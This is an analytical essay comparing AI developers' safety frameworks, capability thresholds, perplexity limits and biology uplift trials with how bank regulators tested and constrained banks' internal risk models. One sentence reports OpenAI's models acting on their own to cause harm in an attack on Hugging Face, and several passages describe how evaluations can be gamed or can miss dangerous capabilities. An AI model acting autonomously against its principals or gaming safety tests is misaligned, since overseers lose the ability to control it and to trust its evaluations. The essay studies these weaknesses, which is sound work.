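Some of the gaps in the frameworks arose because developers removed risks that earlier versions had included. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it listed cyber operations as a possible threat without setting a definite threshold. Version 3.0 dropped the cyber category in February 2026. By version 3.2, in April, the weapons thresholds covered only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's original 2023 framework tracked radiological and nuclear weapons and persuasion, none of which is a tracked category in the second version.

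Anterola and colleagues compare two models released in April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classed the model as "High" and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but this triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities and restricts its general-use models, so the gap is mainly in what the company has publicly promised.

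OpenAI still had a threshold for this danger, so the blind spot was not shared. The risks that most frameworks leave out are more worrying. Only five of the twelve frameworks covered loss of control or autonomous action in any form, and OpenAI's was not one of them. OpenAI did track cyber ability, but the harm in the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's models acting on their own, not from a customer misusing them.

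If developers all use the four features that the Forum describes to decide which risks to cover, they could also all overlook the same kind of harm. A danger that builds up slowly, or one for which nobody can yet describe a credible path, would probably not qualify. Leaving such risks out may be sensible, since a framework that covered every conceivable danger would be unworkable.

### The case for common thresholds

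Anterola and colleagues are more concerned about differences between frameworks. If outsiders can't compare companies' thresholds, one company can adopt weak safeguards while claiming commitments much like its competitors', and the others feel pressure to follow. They propose a common floor for each risk, consisting of a minimum trigger and a shared way to measure it. Any company could exceed that floor.

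For misuse, they start from expected harm. Each type of attack contributes

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm of a success. They subtract the harm expected without AI and scale the rest by how widely the developer releases the model. A model that anyone can download might do more harm than an equally capable one that only vetted customers can use.

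**Cyberattacks.** A model reaches the lowest cyber trigger if it can ever complete the 32-step attack within a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). No model released before 2026 had done so. To stop one lucky run from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the statistical method they chose, that happens as soon as a model succeeds once. The result also depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts.

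Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model at the level of Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion of harm a year. To bring this below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that these figures depend heavily on their assumptions and leave out the use of AI for defense, but their trigger doesn't depend on the dollar estimate.

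**Biology.** They conclude that nobody can yet set a defensible floor. There are almost no sophisticated biological attacks from which to estimate N, P or h. They also found no test that covers the whole attack, still distinguishes between the best models and has been checked by other groups. The closest is Anthropic's trials with experts, in which Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 1.97-fold, just below a preset signal of two. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials had small samples and no published confidence intervals, so these differences could be noise.

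**AI research.** For this risk, the paper looks for a threshold that fits the language of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the normal rate, which gives 12 months of extra progress over a year. OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If that means three months, the extra progress is (5 − 1) × 3, which is also 12 months. The paper adopts OpenAI's version because it takes a more advanced model to trigger it, so all three companies should be able to accept it.

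On an index of progress that combines many benchmarks, Mythos Preview scored 161, against 145 for a model that Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year. The baseline, the rate between two earlier Claude models, was about 16 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times.

This floor shows a weakness of building a common rule from what every company already accepts. A developer whose progress ran at three times the baseline for several years would never cross it, although Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge other problems, including that the index doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration, and that a company could delay a release to make its progress look slower.

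The shared cyber test could also lead developers to underestimate their models in the same way. Success in the simulated attack rises with the token budget, and researchers have not found a point where it levels off. A model might fail with 100 million tokens but succeed with a billion. If every developer stops at the smaller budget, none of them will learn from this test that such a model can succeed.

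### Perplexity as a common limit

OpenAI has proposed a much broader common measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published on 22 November 2026, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. It calls for limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would promise not to cross until they had met a specific goal for understanding and monitoring AI. Altman supported the idea, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

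OpenAI also published scores for its own models, although this gives competitors a clearer view of its progress. The scores measure loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but he doesn't know what they will be and warns that "we may not be testing for them today".

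The best argument for a limit on general ability is that it could make developers stop before they reach a danger no one has foreseen. Tests for biology or hacking can only find dangers that someone has thought of, so developers who share the same list of risks also share its blind spots. A general limit would reduce those blind spots, but every developer would then depend on one number, which has at least three flaws.

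Loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 60. If one divides the passage into 60 tokens and the other into 80, they score 1.0 and 0.75 per token. Developers could correct for this by measuring loss per word, and OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment would be easy.

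Perplexity also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The models became far more capable over that period, mostly through later training, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of this progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, raises the same problem and includes Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks a limit based on it would need other measures to make up for its drawbacks.

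The third flaw is that developers could game it. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities the developer cared about. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures are easier to game, but agreed that someone could do this deliberately.

On 30 November, OpenAI followed up with its call for shared standards. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company has not said where the first limit would be or what evidence would pass the check, so the proposal may be strict or lax. The "other measurements" will probably matter more than perplexity.

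### Common rules with different tests

Developers can follow a common rule and still run some different tests. They could agree on which risks to cover, what counts as too dangerous, which baseline to use and how hard to try to bring out a model's abilities. They could also share one set of tests, so that outsiders can compare their results, and each add tests of their own.

In the earlier example, suppose the common battery still misses the ability 20% of the time, and each of the three developers adds a private battery with the same miss rate. If the private batteries' misses have a correlation of 0.25 with one another but are independent of the common battery's, the chance that all four batteries miss the ability is 20% of 5.6%, or about 1%, down from 20% with the common battery alone. Most of that reduction would remain even if the batteries overlapped somewhat more, provided that developers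 shared what they found.

This arrangement reduces the trade-off between comparability and variety, but it produces more false alarms. If each private battery wrongly reports a danger 10% of the time and the batteries are independent, at least one of the three will do so 27% of the time. Developers would then have to decide whether one alarm requires all of them to add safeguards. If so, they will sometimes add unnecessary ones. Otherwise, a developer can dismiss a competitor's warning as a mistake.

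Developers also have little incentive to make their private tests good, since a weak test is cheaper and less likely to lead to expensive safeguards. Common rules could set a minimum effort, but they can't easily require a developer to look for something that nobody else has thought of. Someone who doesn't pay for the safeguards may look harder. Under Pachocki's proposal, Stanciuc reports, developers would check one another's safety claims. A competitor would have little reason to overlook a danger but might have reason to exaggerate one.

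## Does a result below the threshold show that a model is safe?

A developer whose tests find no dangerous capability can truthfully report that result, but the model may still have one. The chance that it does depends on how often the tests miss such capabilities and how common they are among similar models.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule combines these quantities. Let p be the share of models that have the ability, d the share of those models that the test catches, and f the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags. The chance that a model has the ability even though it passed is

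P(ability | pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose 30 out of 100 models have a dangerous ability, and a test catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless models. Then 9 capable models and 63 harmless ones pass, so the chance that a passing model has the ability is 9 in 72, or 12.5%. Training and weak elicitation can make the test less sensitive, and a developer may optimise against it. If it catches only 30% of the capable models, 21 of them pass, and the chance rises to 21 in 84, or 25%.

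| Share of capable models caught | Models that pass, out of 100 | Capable models among them | Chance that a passing model has the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66 | 3 | 4.5% |
| 70% | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| 30% | 84 | 21 | 25% |
| 10% | 90 | 27 | 30% |

In the last row, the test flags capable models and harmless models equally often, so a pass provides no information. More models also pass the weaker tests, so someone who only counted passes could conclude that models were becoming safer when the tests were getting worse.

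A pass also becomes weaker evidence of safety as models improve, even if the test stays equally good. If 60 of the 100 models have the ability, a model that passes the better test still has a 33% chance of having it, and one that passes the test that catches only 30% has a 54% chance. A developer can't put its own numbers into the formula because nobody knows how many current models have a given dangerous ability or how many of those the tests miss.

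### Healthy ratios at failing banks

Banks' capital ratios gave similar reassurance before the 2008 crisis. In *Markets Are the Best Judge of Bank Capital*, a 2009 Financial Times article, Andrew Kuritzkes and Hal Scott looked at five large American institutions that failed or had to merge in 2008: Bear Stearns, Washington Mutual, Lehman Brothers, Wachovia and Merrill Lynch. They reported that the five had risk-weighted capital ratios of between 12.3% and 16.1% in their last quarterly disclosures, when the international minimum was 8%.

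The banks may have calculated their ratios correctly. Losses often appear late in accounts, and a bank can have adequate capital on paper and still collapse when its lenders refuse to renew their loans. A capital ratio doesn't measure that danger well, just as a biology test doesn't measure a model's skill at hacking. Five failures also can't show that the ratio was useless, since even a good test misses some cases. To judge whether it was useful, one has to compare banks that failed with banks that survived.

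Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England tested which measures of capital distinguished the banks that later failed in *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a 2012 speech. Their sample was about 100 of the world's largest banks, each with assets of more than $100 billion at the end of 2006. The simple leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without risk weights, had a statistically significant relationship with failure. The risk-weighted ratio did not, although regulators and banks had put far more work into it.

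This result comes from one crisis and a fairly small group of banks, and it depends on whether a bank that a government rescued counts as a failure. Other research is more favorable to risk weights. In *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure* (2000), Arturo Estrella, Sangkyun Park and Stavros Peristiani studied American bank failures of the early 1990s. Simple ratios predicted failure about as well as the risk-weighted ratio over one or two years, but the risk-weighted ratio did better over longer periods. In *The More the Merrier?* (2021), Marcus Buckmann and colleagues studied large banks' figures from 2005 and 2006. A combination of the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding identified most of the banks that later failed, with fewer false alarms than any of the three alone. The risk-weighted ratio therefore seems to have given some information about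 which banks would fail, but much less than its precision suggested.

The leverage ratio may also have predicted well partly because few countries limited it before the crisis, so most banks had little reason to make it look good. (The next section covers what happened when regulators turned it into a rule.)

### Biology tests at Anthropic

Anthropic's biology tests show how hard it can be to interpret a result near a threshold. By early 2026, Anthropic had found that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22% for human experts. It also beat the human baseline on all four laboratory knowledge tasks that Anthropic took from another benchmark. On two longer virology tasks, Anthropic's models scored as high as 0.89 and 0.91, above a preset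 threshold of 0.8.

These results meant that Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but they didn't show that it was high. A test of knowledge doesn't show whether someone could carry out a months-long project. Anthropic says it is uncertain because it doesn't know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions) matters, and it has to test models on safer substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

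An earlier trial came closer to measuring practical help. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Each group had eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). It listed no comparable trial at six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

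The internet group scored 25%. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much, which is below the threshold of 2.8 times. But Anthropic gives the score as 63% plus or minus 13 points, a range of 50% to 76%, which includes the 70% needed to reach the threshold. The trial therefore couldn't show which side of the threshold the model was on, even if the internet group's score was exact. All the plans also contained critical errors, so a score above the threshold would not have meant that they could work.

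The result for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 was much clearer. Its group scored 42%, plus or minus 11 points, and even the top of that range was well below 70%.

According to its system card, Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with its standard protections and Opus 4 with the stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company as saying at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold.

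### The laboratory trial

Anthropic also supported a large trial in a wet lab, where people handle real samples, but did not name the trial in its announcement. It was probably the one that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, helped pay for that trial, and several Anthropic employees helped design and run it.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, without their usual classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials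 and did not form a complete process. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial provides little evidence about whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

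Such a result should change someone's mind only a little. Suppose a biologist initially saw a 30% chance that the models doubled a novice's odds of success, and otherwise expected no effect. If the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and a 5% chance of a false alarm, then by Bayes' rule a negative result should lower that 30% only to about 22%.

The other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models succeeded at growing cells more often (69% against 55%) and about six days earlier. A larger share of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added an analysis that combined all the tasks. It estimated that the models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. That makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely for these models and users.

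The trial is weaker evidence about other users and later models. Four in ten participants with access to the models never uploaded an image for help, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case, because people may learn to use models better and later models may be more accurate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could be hard for a real attacker.

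*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based work and found much larger gains. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. The two studies' results may differ partly because a model can explain a technique more easily than it can teach someone to perform it.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, question how much of an obstacle tacit knowledge is, partly by pointing to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They warn that safety assessments which rely on this obstacle may create "a false sense of security". One success in chemistry is weak evidence about novices in biology, since it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. But the low completion rates in the trial don't refute their view,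 because five people managed the core tasks in eight weeks without any AI.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky calls the gap between these two kinds of evidence a "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A developer in this zone can't make a good case that the risk is low and can't convince most people that it is high. He expects Anthropic to remain there for a long time.

The early frameworks relied on the assumption that a model would cross a recognisable threshold early enough for companies to avoid causing serious danger, and that the evidence by then would be strong enough to persuade governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold to meet both conditions. He believes that if a company stopped to warn people while the evidence was still ambiguous, most would see it as a false alarm.

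Weak tests therefore make both results less informative. In the Bayes example, a flagged model has a 75% chance of having the ability if the test detects 70% of capable models, but only a 56% chance if it detects 30%. A government deciding on an expensive restriction would have good reason to want more certainty than that.

Better studies may not close the gap soon because they take so long. In a post for METR (2026), one of the people who ran the Active Site trial writes that four new frontier models came out while it was under way. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. By the time researchers can show how much one generation of models helps novices, people are using the next. The results provide a baseline for later trials, but they can't show that a model the participants never used is safe.

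Anthropic's risk ratings can also hide this uncertainty. In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon "very low but not negligible". In the same report, it said that its best models might already meet the capability threshold for this danger. The two statements are compatible because the low rating depended mostly on safeguards, including biological weapons filters. But Constantin reports that these filters were off until April on Anthropic's contractor platforms, which about 50,000 people could access.

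### Do people over-read the results?

Directors approve plans partly based on a developer's determinations of whether its models have crossed a threshold, and legislators have built laws around the frameworks that produce these determinations. Customers may take a determination as a sign that a product is safe to use, and competitors may treat a cleared model as the baseline for their own. These groups often see only the conclusion, so they could easily take "we have not shown that the model crossed the threshold" to mean "the model did not cross it".

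There are examples of this, but no study seems to have measured how common it is. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported in 2025 that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold, though it added that Anthropic couldn't rule the danger out. The quoted claim is firmer than Anthropic's own statement that it had not yet determined whether the model had passed. In the online discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one commenter found it confusing that a company could treat a model as if it had reached a level without concluding that it had.

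Experts who had time to study the evidence seem to have been more careful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey about the Active Site trial, in which forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. They thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double, so they didn't treat success in a laboratory as equivalent to danger in the world. METR adds that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after the trial, which is about what a weak negative result justifies. The forecasters' agreement doesn't prove that they were right, though, since they had all seen the same trial.

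Governments may have paid too little attention to an ambiguous warning, rather than putting too much faith in a result below the threshold. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help create agreement about the risks, but found that its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for action across the industry. It also blames a political climate that favors competitiveness over safety. Boards are harder to judge. Anthropic wrote its 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards partly for its board, but the public can't see how the directors used it.

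Investors' reliance on triple-A ratings before 2008 is much better documented than any tendency to read too much into AI evaluations. AI thresholds could plausibly give false assurance, and there are a few small examples of this, but nobody has shown that it has changed an important decision.

### When a flawed test beats no test

A flawed test can still reduce risk. In the Bayes example, even the version that catches only 30% of capable models identifies 9 of the 30, and a developer can add safeguards to those. Whether the test makes people safer overall depends on what the developer does with the models that pass and what it would have done without the test.

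Suppose each capable model causes one unit of expected harm without safeguards, half a unit with basic safeguards, and none with full safeguards. Every model the test flags gets full safeguards.

| Policy | Expected harm from 100 models |
|---|---|
| No test, and every model gets basic safeguards | 15 |
| Test catches 70%, and models that pass get no safeguards | 9 |
| Test catches 30%, and models that pass get no safeguards | 21 |
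| Test catches 30%, and models that pass keep basic safeguards | 10.5 |

The weak test does more harm than no test if developers treat a pass as permission to remove safeguards they would otherwise have kept, but it reduces harm if they keep those safeguards. If a developer would take no precautions without a test, the harm without a test is 30, and every policy in the table reduces it.

Anthropic's approach to biology since Opus 4 is close to the last row, but stricter. Anthropic requires ASL-3 safeguards for any model whose general abilities match or exceed those of Opus 4, without first proving that the model is dangerous. A dangerous ability that tests miss therefore does less damage, because the safeguards are already in place. Anthropic saves its expensive human trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter protection.

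Building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed also has a practical advantage. METR points out that classifiers for dangerous requests probably took months to build. A company that waits for proof may have to rush them or delay its model, whereas one that starts early can use customers' complaints to make them block fewer harmless questions. If a later trial finds more danger than expected, a company can still tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but not on one that people have already downloaded.

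This defence works best when the safeguards are practical to adopt, as the ASL-3 protections were but protection against state-backed thieves was not. It also requires developers to be open about what their tests can't establish. In February, for example, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not meet the threshold for novel biological weapons, but said its judgement that the risk was "low" carried "substantial uncertainty". It also acknowledged that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most.

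Safeguards adopted when the risk is in doubt can also protect against people the tests did not cover. The Active Site trial studied novices, but CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways it thought could support the development of biological weapons.

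## What did bank regulators try, and did it work?

When regulators let banks use internal models in 1996, they expected some banks to understate their risks, so they also introduced a test of the models. They have since added inspections, simpler measures of capital, data from past crises and requirements to hold extra capital in good years. Several of these remedies made banks safer, but most also gave banks something new to adapt to, and competition between countries has delayed or weakened some of them.

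### Counting the bad days

Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank checks its VaR forecasts against what happened. Every quarter it looks back over the past 250 or so trading days and counts its exceptions, the days when it lost more than its 1% VaR. An accurate model should produce two or three. To calculate required capital, the bank multiplies its VaR by at least three, and the multiplier rises with the number of exceptions.

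| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3.00 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 |

A bank with an average ten-day VaR of $30 million therefore needs $90 million of capital in the green zone and $120 million in the red zone. The Committee chose the increases in the multiplier to correct the error implied by the number of exceptions. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's VaR covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If trading results follow a bell curve, VaR would have to be about 14% higher to cover 99%, and raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 raises required capital by roughly that much.

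The number of exceptions depends a lot on luck. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more, while a model that covers only 98% of days has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. A stricter limit would catch more bad models but also penalise more accurate ones. The Committee therefore rejected a single threshold and created the yellow zone, where a bank faces a higher multiplier unless it can show that its model is sound. In the red zone the increase is almost automatic, and the supervisor can forbid the bank to use the model.

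The Committee's probabilities also allow a rough estimate of whether a bank gains by understating its risk. Suppose a bank's true VaR is 100, its results follow a bell curve, and the supervisor's only response is to apply the multipliers.

| Share of days the reported VaR covers | Reported VaR | Average multiplier | Average capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 100 | 3.05 | 305 |
| 98% | 88.3 | 3.32 | 293 |
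| 97% | 80.8 | 3.63 | 294 |
| 95% | 70.7 | 3.94 | 279 |

The bank needs less capital in every case where it understates its risk. The penalty multiplies the VaR that the bank reported, so a lower report also makes the penalty smaller. The multiplier is capped at four, so a bank reporting half its true VaR would never need more than 200. Only the threat of losing permission to use its own model, or some other response from the supervisor, could deter such a bank.

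This helps explain the evidence that banks short of equity underreported their risk despite the backtests. *Banks Next Top Model* concludes from data on 19 banks that the penalties gave them little incentive to improve their models. In its theory, the best penalty for a failure is heavier if the bank had reported low risk, but the Basel penalty is then smaller in dollars.

The same paper criticises the latest Basel rules for halving the penalties. The Basel Committee now adds at most 0.5 to the multiplier, down from 1. But the starting multiplier has also fallen, from 3 to 1.5, so ten exceptions still raise the requirement by a third, which is the same weak penalty as in 1996.

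A second fault of backtesting is that exceptions tend to cluster in a crisis, so the penalties rise when banks are least able to bear them. The 1996 document made an allowance for cases where a sudden market change caused many exceptions, but only in extraordinary circumstances. In 2020, when the pandemic shook markets, European Union lawmakers let supervisors disregard exceptions that did not come from faults in a bank's model.

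### Inspecting the models

A daily backtest is of little use for loans, which may take years to go bad, so supervisors have to examine the models themselves. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, began a targeted review of their internal models in 2016 and carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. It could not check everything, so it concentrated on the topics it thought contributed most to unjustified differences between banks.

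The ECB (2021) reported more than 5,000 findings from its review of banks' models and ordered the banks to correct the faults. Risk-weighted assets for the models it investigated rose by 12%, or about €275 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, that corresponds to €22 billion of extra capital. The Risk.net article *ECB’s models review heaped €275bn of extra RWAs on banks* calculates that the review lowered the banks' core capital ratios by an average of 0.71 percentage points.

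This is some of the best evidence that inspections make a difference, because the changes were large and raised measured risk overall. The changes don't show that banks had understated their risks on purpose, because an inspector may also ask for a higher estimate when a bank has too little data or has misread a rule. The review mainly tested whether models followed the rules, and a compliant model can still underestimate losses. The review took about five years, and banks keep revising their models after the inspectors leave.

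### Taking models away

For operational risk, such as fraud, regulators eventually gave up on internal models. Basel II had let banks estimate the loss they would exceed in only one year out of a thousand. No bank's records go back far enough to check such an estimate, so banks had a lot of freedom in choosing it.

The final version of Basel III, which the Committee agreed in December 2017, replaced these models with a formula that depends mainly on the bank's income. The basic charge is 12% of the first €1 billion of an income-based indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion would need €270 million in capital (€120 million plus €150 million). Regulators can adjust the figure for the bank's past losses, but the EU and the United Kingdom chose not to.

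A bank can't lower this charge by choosing a more optimistic model. But a careful bank now needs as much capital as a careless one with the same income, so the charge gives neither a reason to prevent fraud. Banks could also still lower the charge by reclassifying income if new American proposals are adopted. *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, explains that the proposals would count 70% less of the income and expenses from investment management and some other services, because these activities have caused fewer losses.

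The 2017 agreement also restricted the use of models for lending. Banks can still estimate how likely a large company is to default, but they can no longer estimate how much they would lose if it did. Their estimates also cannot fall below set minimums.

### Limiting what a low estimate can save

A leverage ratio limits a bank's borrowing without any estimate of risk. Basel III requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, which include its assets and some commitments that don't appear on its balance sheet. Ignoring differences in what counts as capital, a bank with $1 billion of company loans and a modeled risk weight of 25% would need $20 million of capital under the risk-based rule but $30 million under the leverage ratio. Pushing the risk weight below 37.5% therefore wouldn't reduce the capital the bank needs.

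There is evidence that simple leverage ratios did well at identifying the banks that failed in 2008, but once the ratio became a requirement, it gave some banks a reason to hold riskier assets. Suppose a bank has $700 million of government bonds with a risk weight of zero and $300 million of company loans with a weight of 100%. The risk-based rule requires $24 million in capital and the leverage ratio requires $30 million. The bank can sell $75 million of bonds and make $75 million of new loans without needing more capital.

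In *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (2020), Dong Beom Choi, Michael Holcomb and Donald Morgan found that the American banks most affected by a stricter leverage rule moved towards riskier securities with higher yields. They did not find that these banks became riskier overall, which suggests that the extra capital made up for the riskier assets.

Banks also adapted to the date on which their leverage was measured. American banks calculated it from daily averages, while many foreign banks used figures from the last day of the quarter. In *Regulatory Arbitrage in the Repo Market* (2015), Benjamin Munyan found that foreign banks withdrew about $170 billion from an American market for short-term secured loans just before the quarter ended and returned soon afterwards. These banks therefore looked smaller in their quarter-end figures than they were on most days.

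The largest banks are similarly tempted to lower their surcharge, an extra capital requirement that rises with their importance to the financial system. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would use yearly averages for more of the figures behind the surcharge, to discourage banks from changing them temporarily in December. It would also make one version of the surcharge rise in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, so a bank near a boundary would gain less by staying below it.

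Leverage ratios can also discourage banks from holding safe assets when markets need them to. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve temporarily let large banks leave Treasury bonds (US government debt) and central bank deposits out of the calculation. American regulators permanently eased the requirement for the largest banks in late 2025. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the following October that banks were using the extra room to hold more Treasury bonds (Campbell 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). Bowman supported the change, so she has an interest in its success, but the increase she described is what we would expect if the old rule had discouraged banks from holding these bonds.

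#### The output floor

Basel III's output floor limits how much a bank can save by using internal models instead of the standard risk weights. If M is the bank's total risk-weighted assets according to its models and S is the total under the standard method, the bank must use

max(M, 0.725 × S).

If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's own models give 50, the bank must use 72.5. With a capital requirement of 8%, it needs 5.8 in capital, compared with 4 under its models and 8 under the standard method. If its models give 80, it uses 80. A bank at the floor gains nothing by lowering its estimate from 50 to 40, because it must use 72.5 either way.

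The floor applies to the whole bank, so cautious estimates in one portfolio can offset very low ones in another. Suppose a bank has two portfolios, each with a standard figure of 100, and its models give 50 for the first and 95 for the second. Its total is 145, exactly 72.5% of the standard total of 200, so the floor does not raise its requirement, even if the estimate of 50 is far too low.

Colliard warned in an early version of his paper on strategic model choice that floors and leverage ratios can backfire. A bank that reaches one of these limits cuts its lending, which pushes up interest rates. Lending then becomes more profitable for banks still above the limit, which gives them more reason to adopt optimistic models and expand. Total risk could rise as a result. This is a theoretical possibility, and it matters most if many banks can still lower their risk estimates before they reach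 the floor.

Another objection is that a high floor leaves banks with little reason to maintain good models. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, a 2016 opinion piece, argued that the leverage ratio already provided a check and that supervisors could reject models they didn't trust. It also warned that common estimates would remove the differences of opinion that stop banks from all behaving alike. Credit Suisse estimated that a 70% floor could have taken up to two percentage points off its capital ratio.

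But banks also need risk estimates for their own decisions. In the German data described earlier, banks' estimates were more accurate for loans where they did not affect capital. A floor could therefore make a bank's estimates more accurate, provided the bank still found its model worth maintaining.

### Using data from bad years

Ordinary VaR falls in quiet years, so in 2009 the Basel Committee added a second figure, stressed VaR. Banks calculate it by applying the price movements of a turbulent 12-month period, such as 2008, to the assets they hold today.

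Suppose a bank's ordinary VaR is 10 in a quiet year and 40 in a crisis, and the multiplier is 3. Under the old rule, the requirement rises from 30 to 120. Adding a stressed VaR that stays at 40, with the same multiplier, makes the total requirement 150 in the quiet year and 240 in the crisis. The bank has much more capital when the crisis begins, and the requirement rises by 60% instead of 300%.

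American banks began to use stressed VaR in 2013. According to *Banks Next Top Model*, they then reported less risk and had more exceptions. The reform made each dollar of reported risk more expensive, so banks had more to gain by understating it. The timing fits the argument that a stricter requirement needs stricter checks, but the sample is small and regulators changed other rules for American banks around the same time, so the effect of stressed VaR alone is uncertain.

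#### The trading-book review

The Committee went further in its Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, completed in 2019. The review replaced both VaR figures with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. Suppose two banks each lose more than $10 million on one day in a hundred, so both have a 1% VaR of $10 million. On those days the first bank loses $12 million on average and the second loses $100 million. These averages are their expected shortfalls over the worst 1% of days.

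The new rules use the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days in a period of stress. If trading results follow a bell curve, this is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 2.33 for a 1% VaR. A bank with rare but very large losses will have a much higher figure. The rules also assume that a bank needs longer to sell some assets than others.

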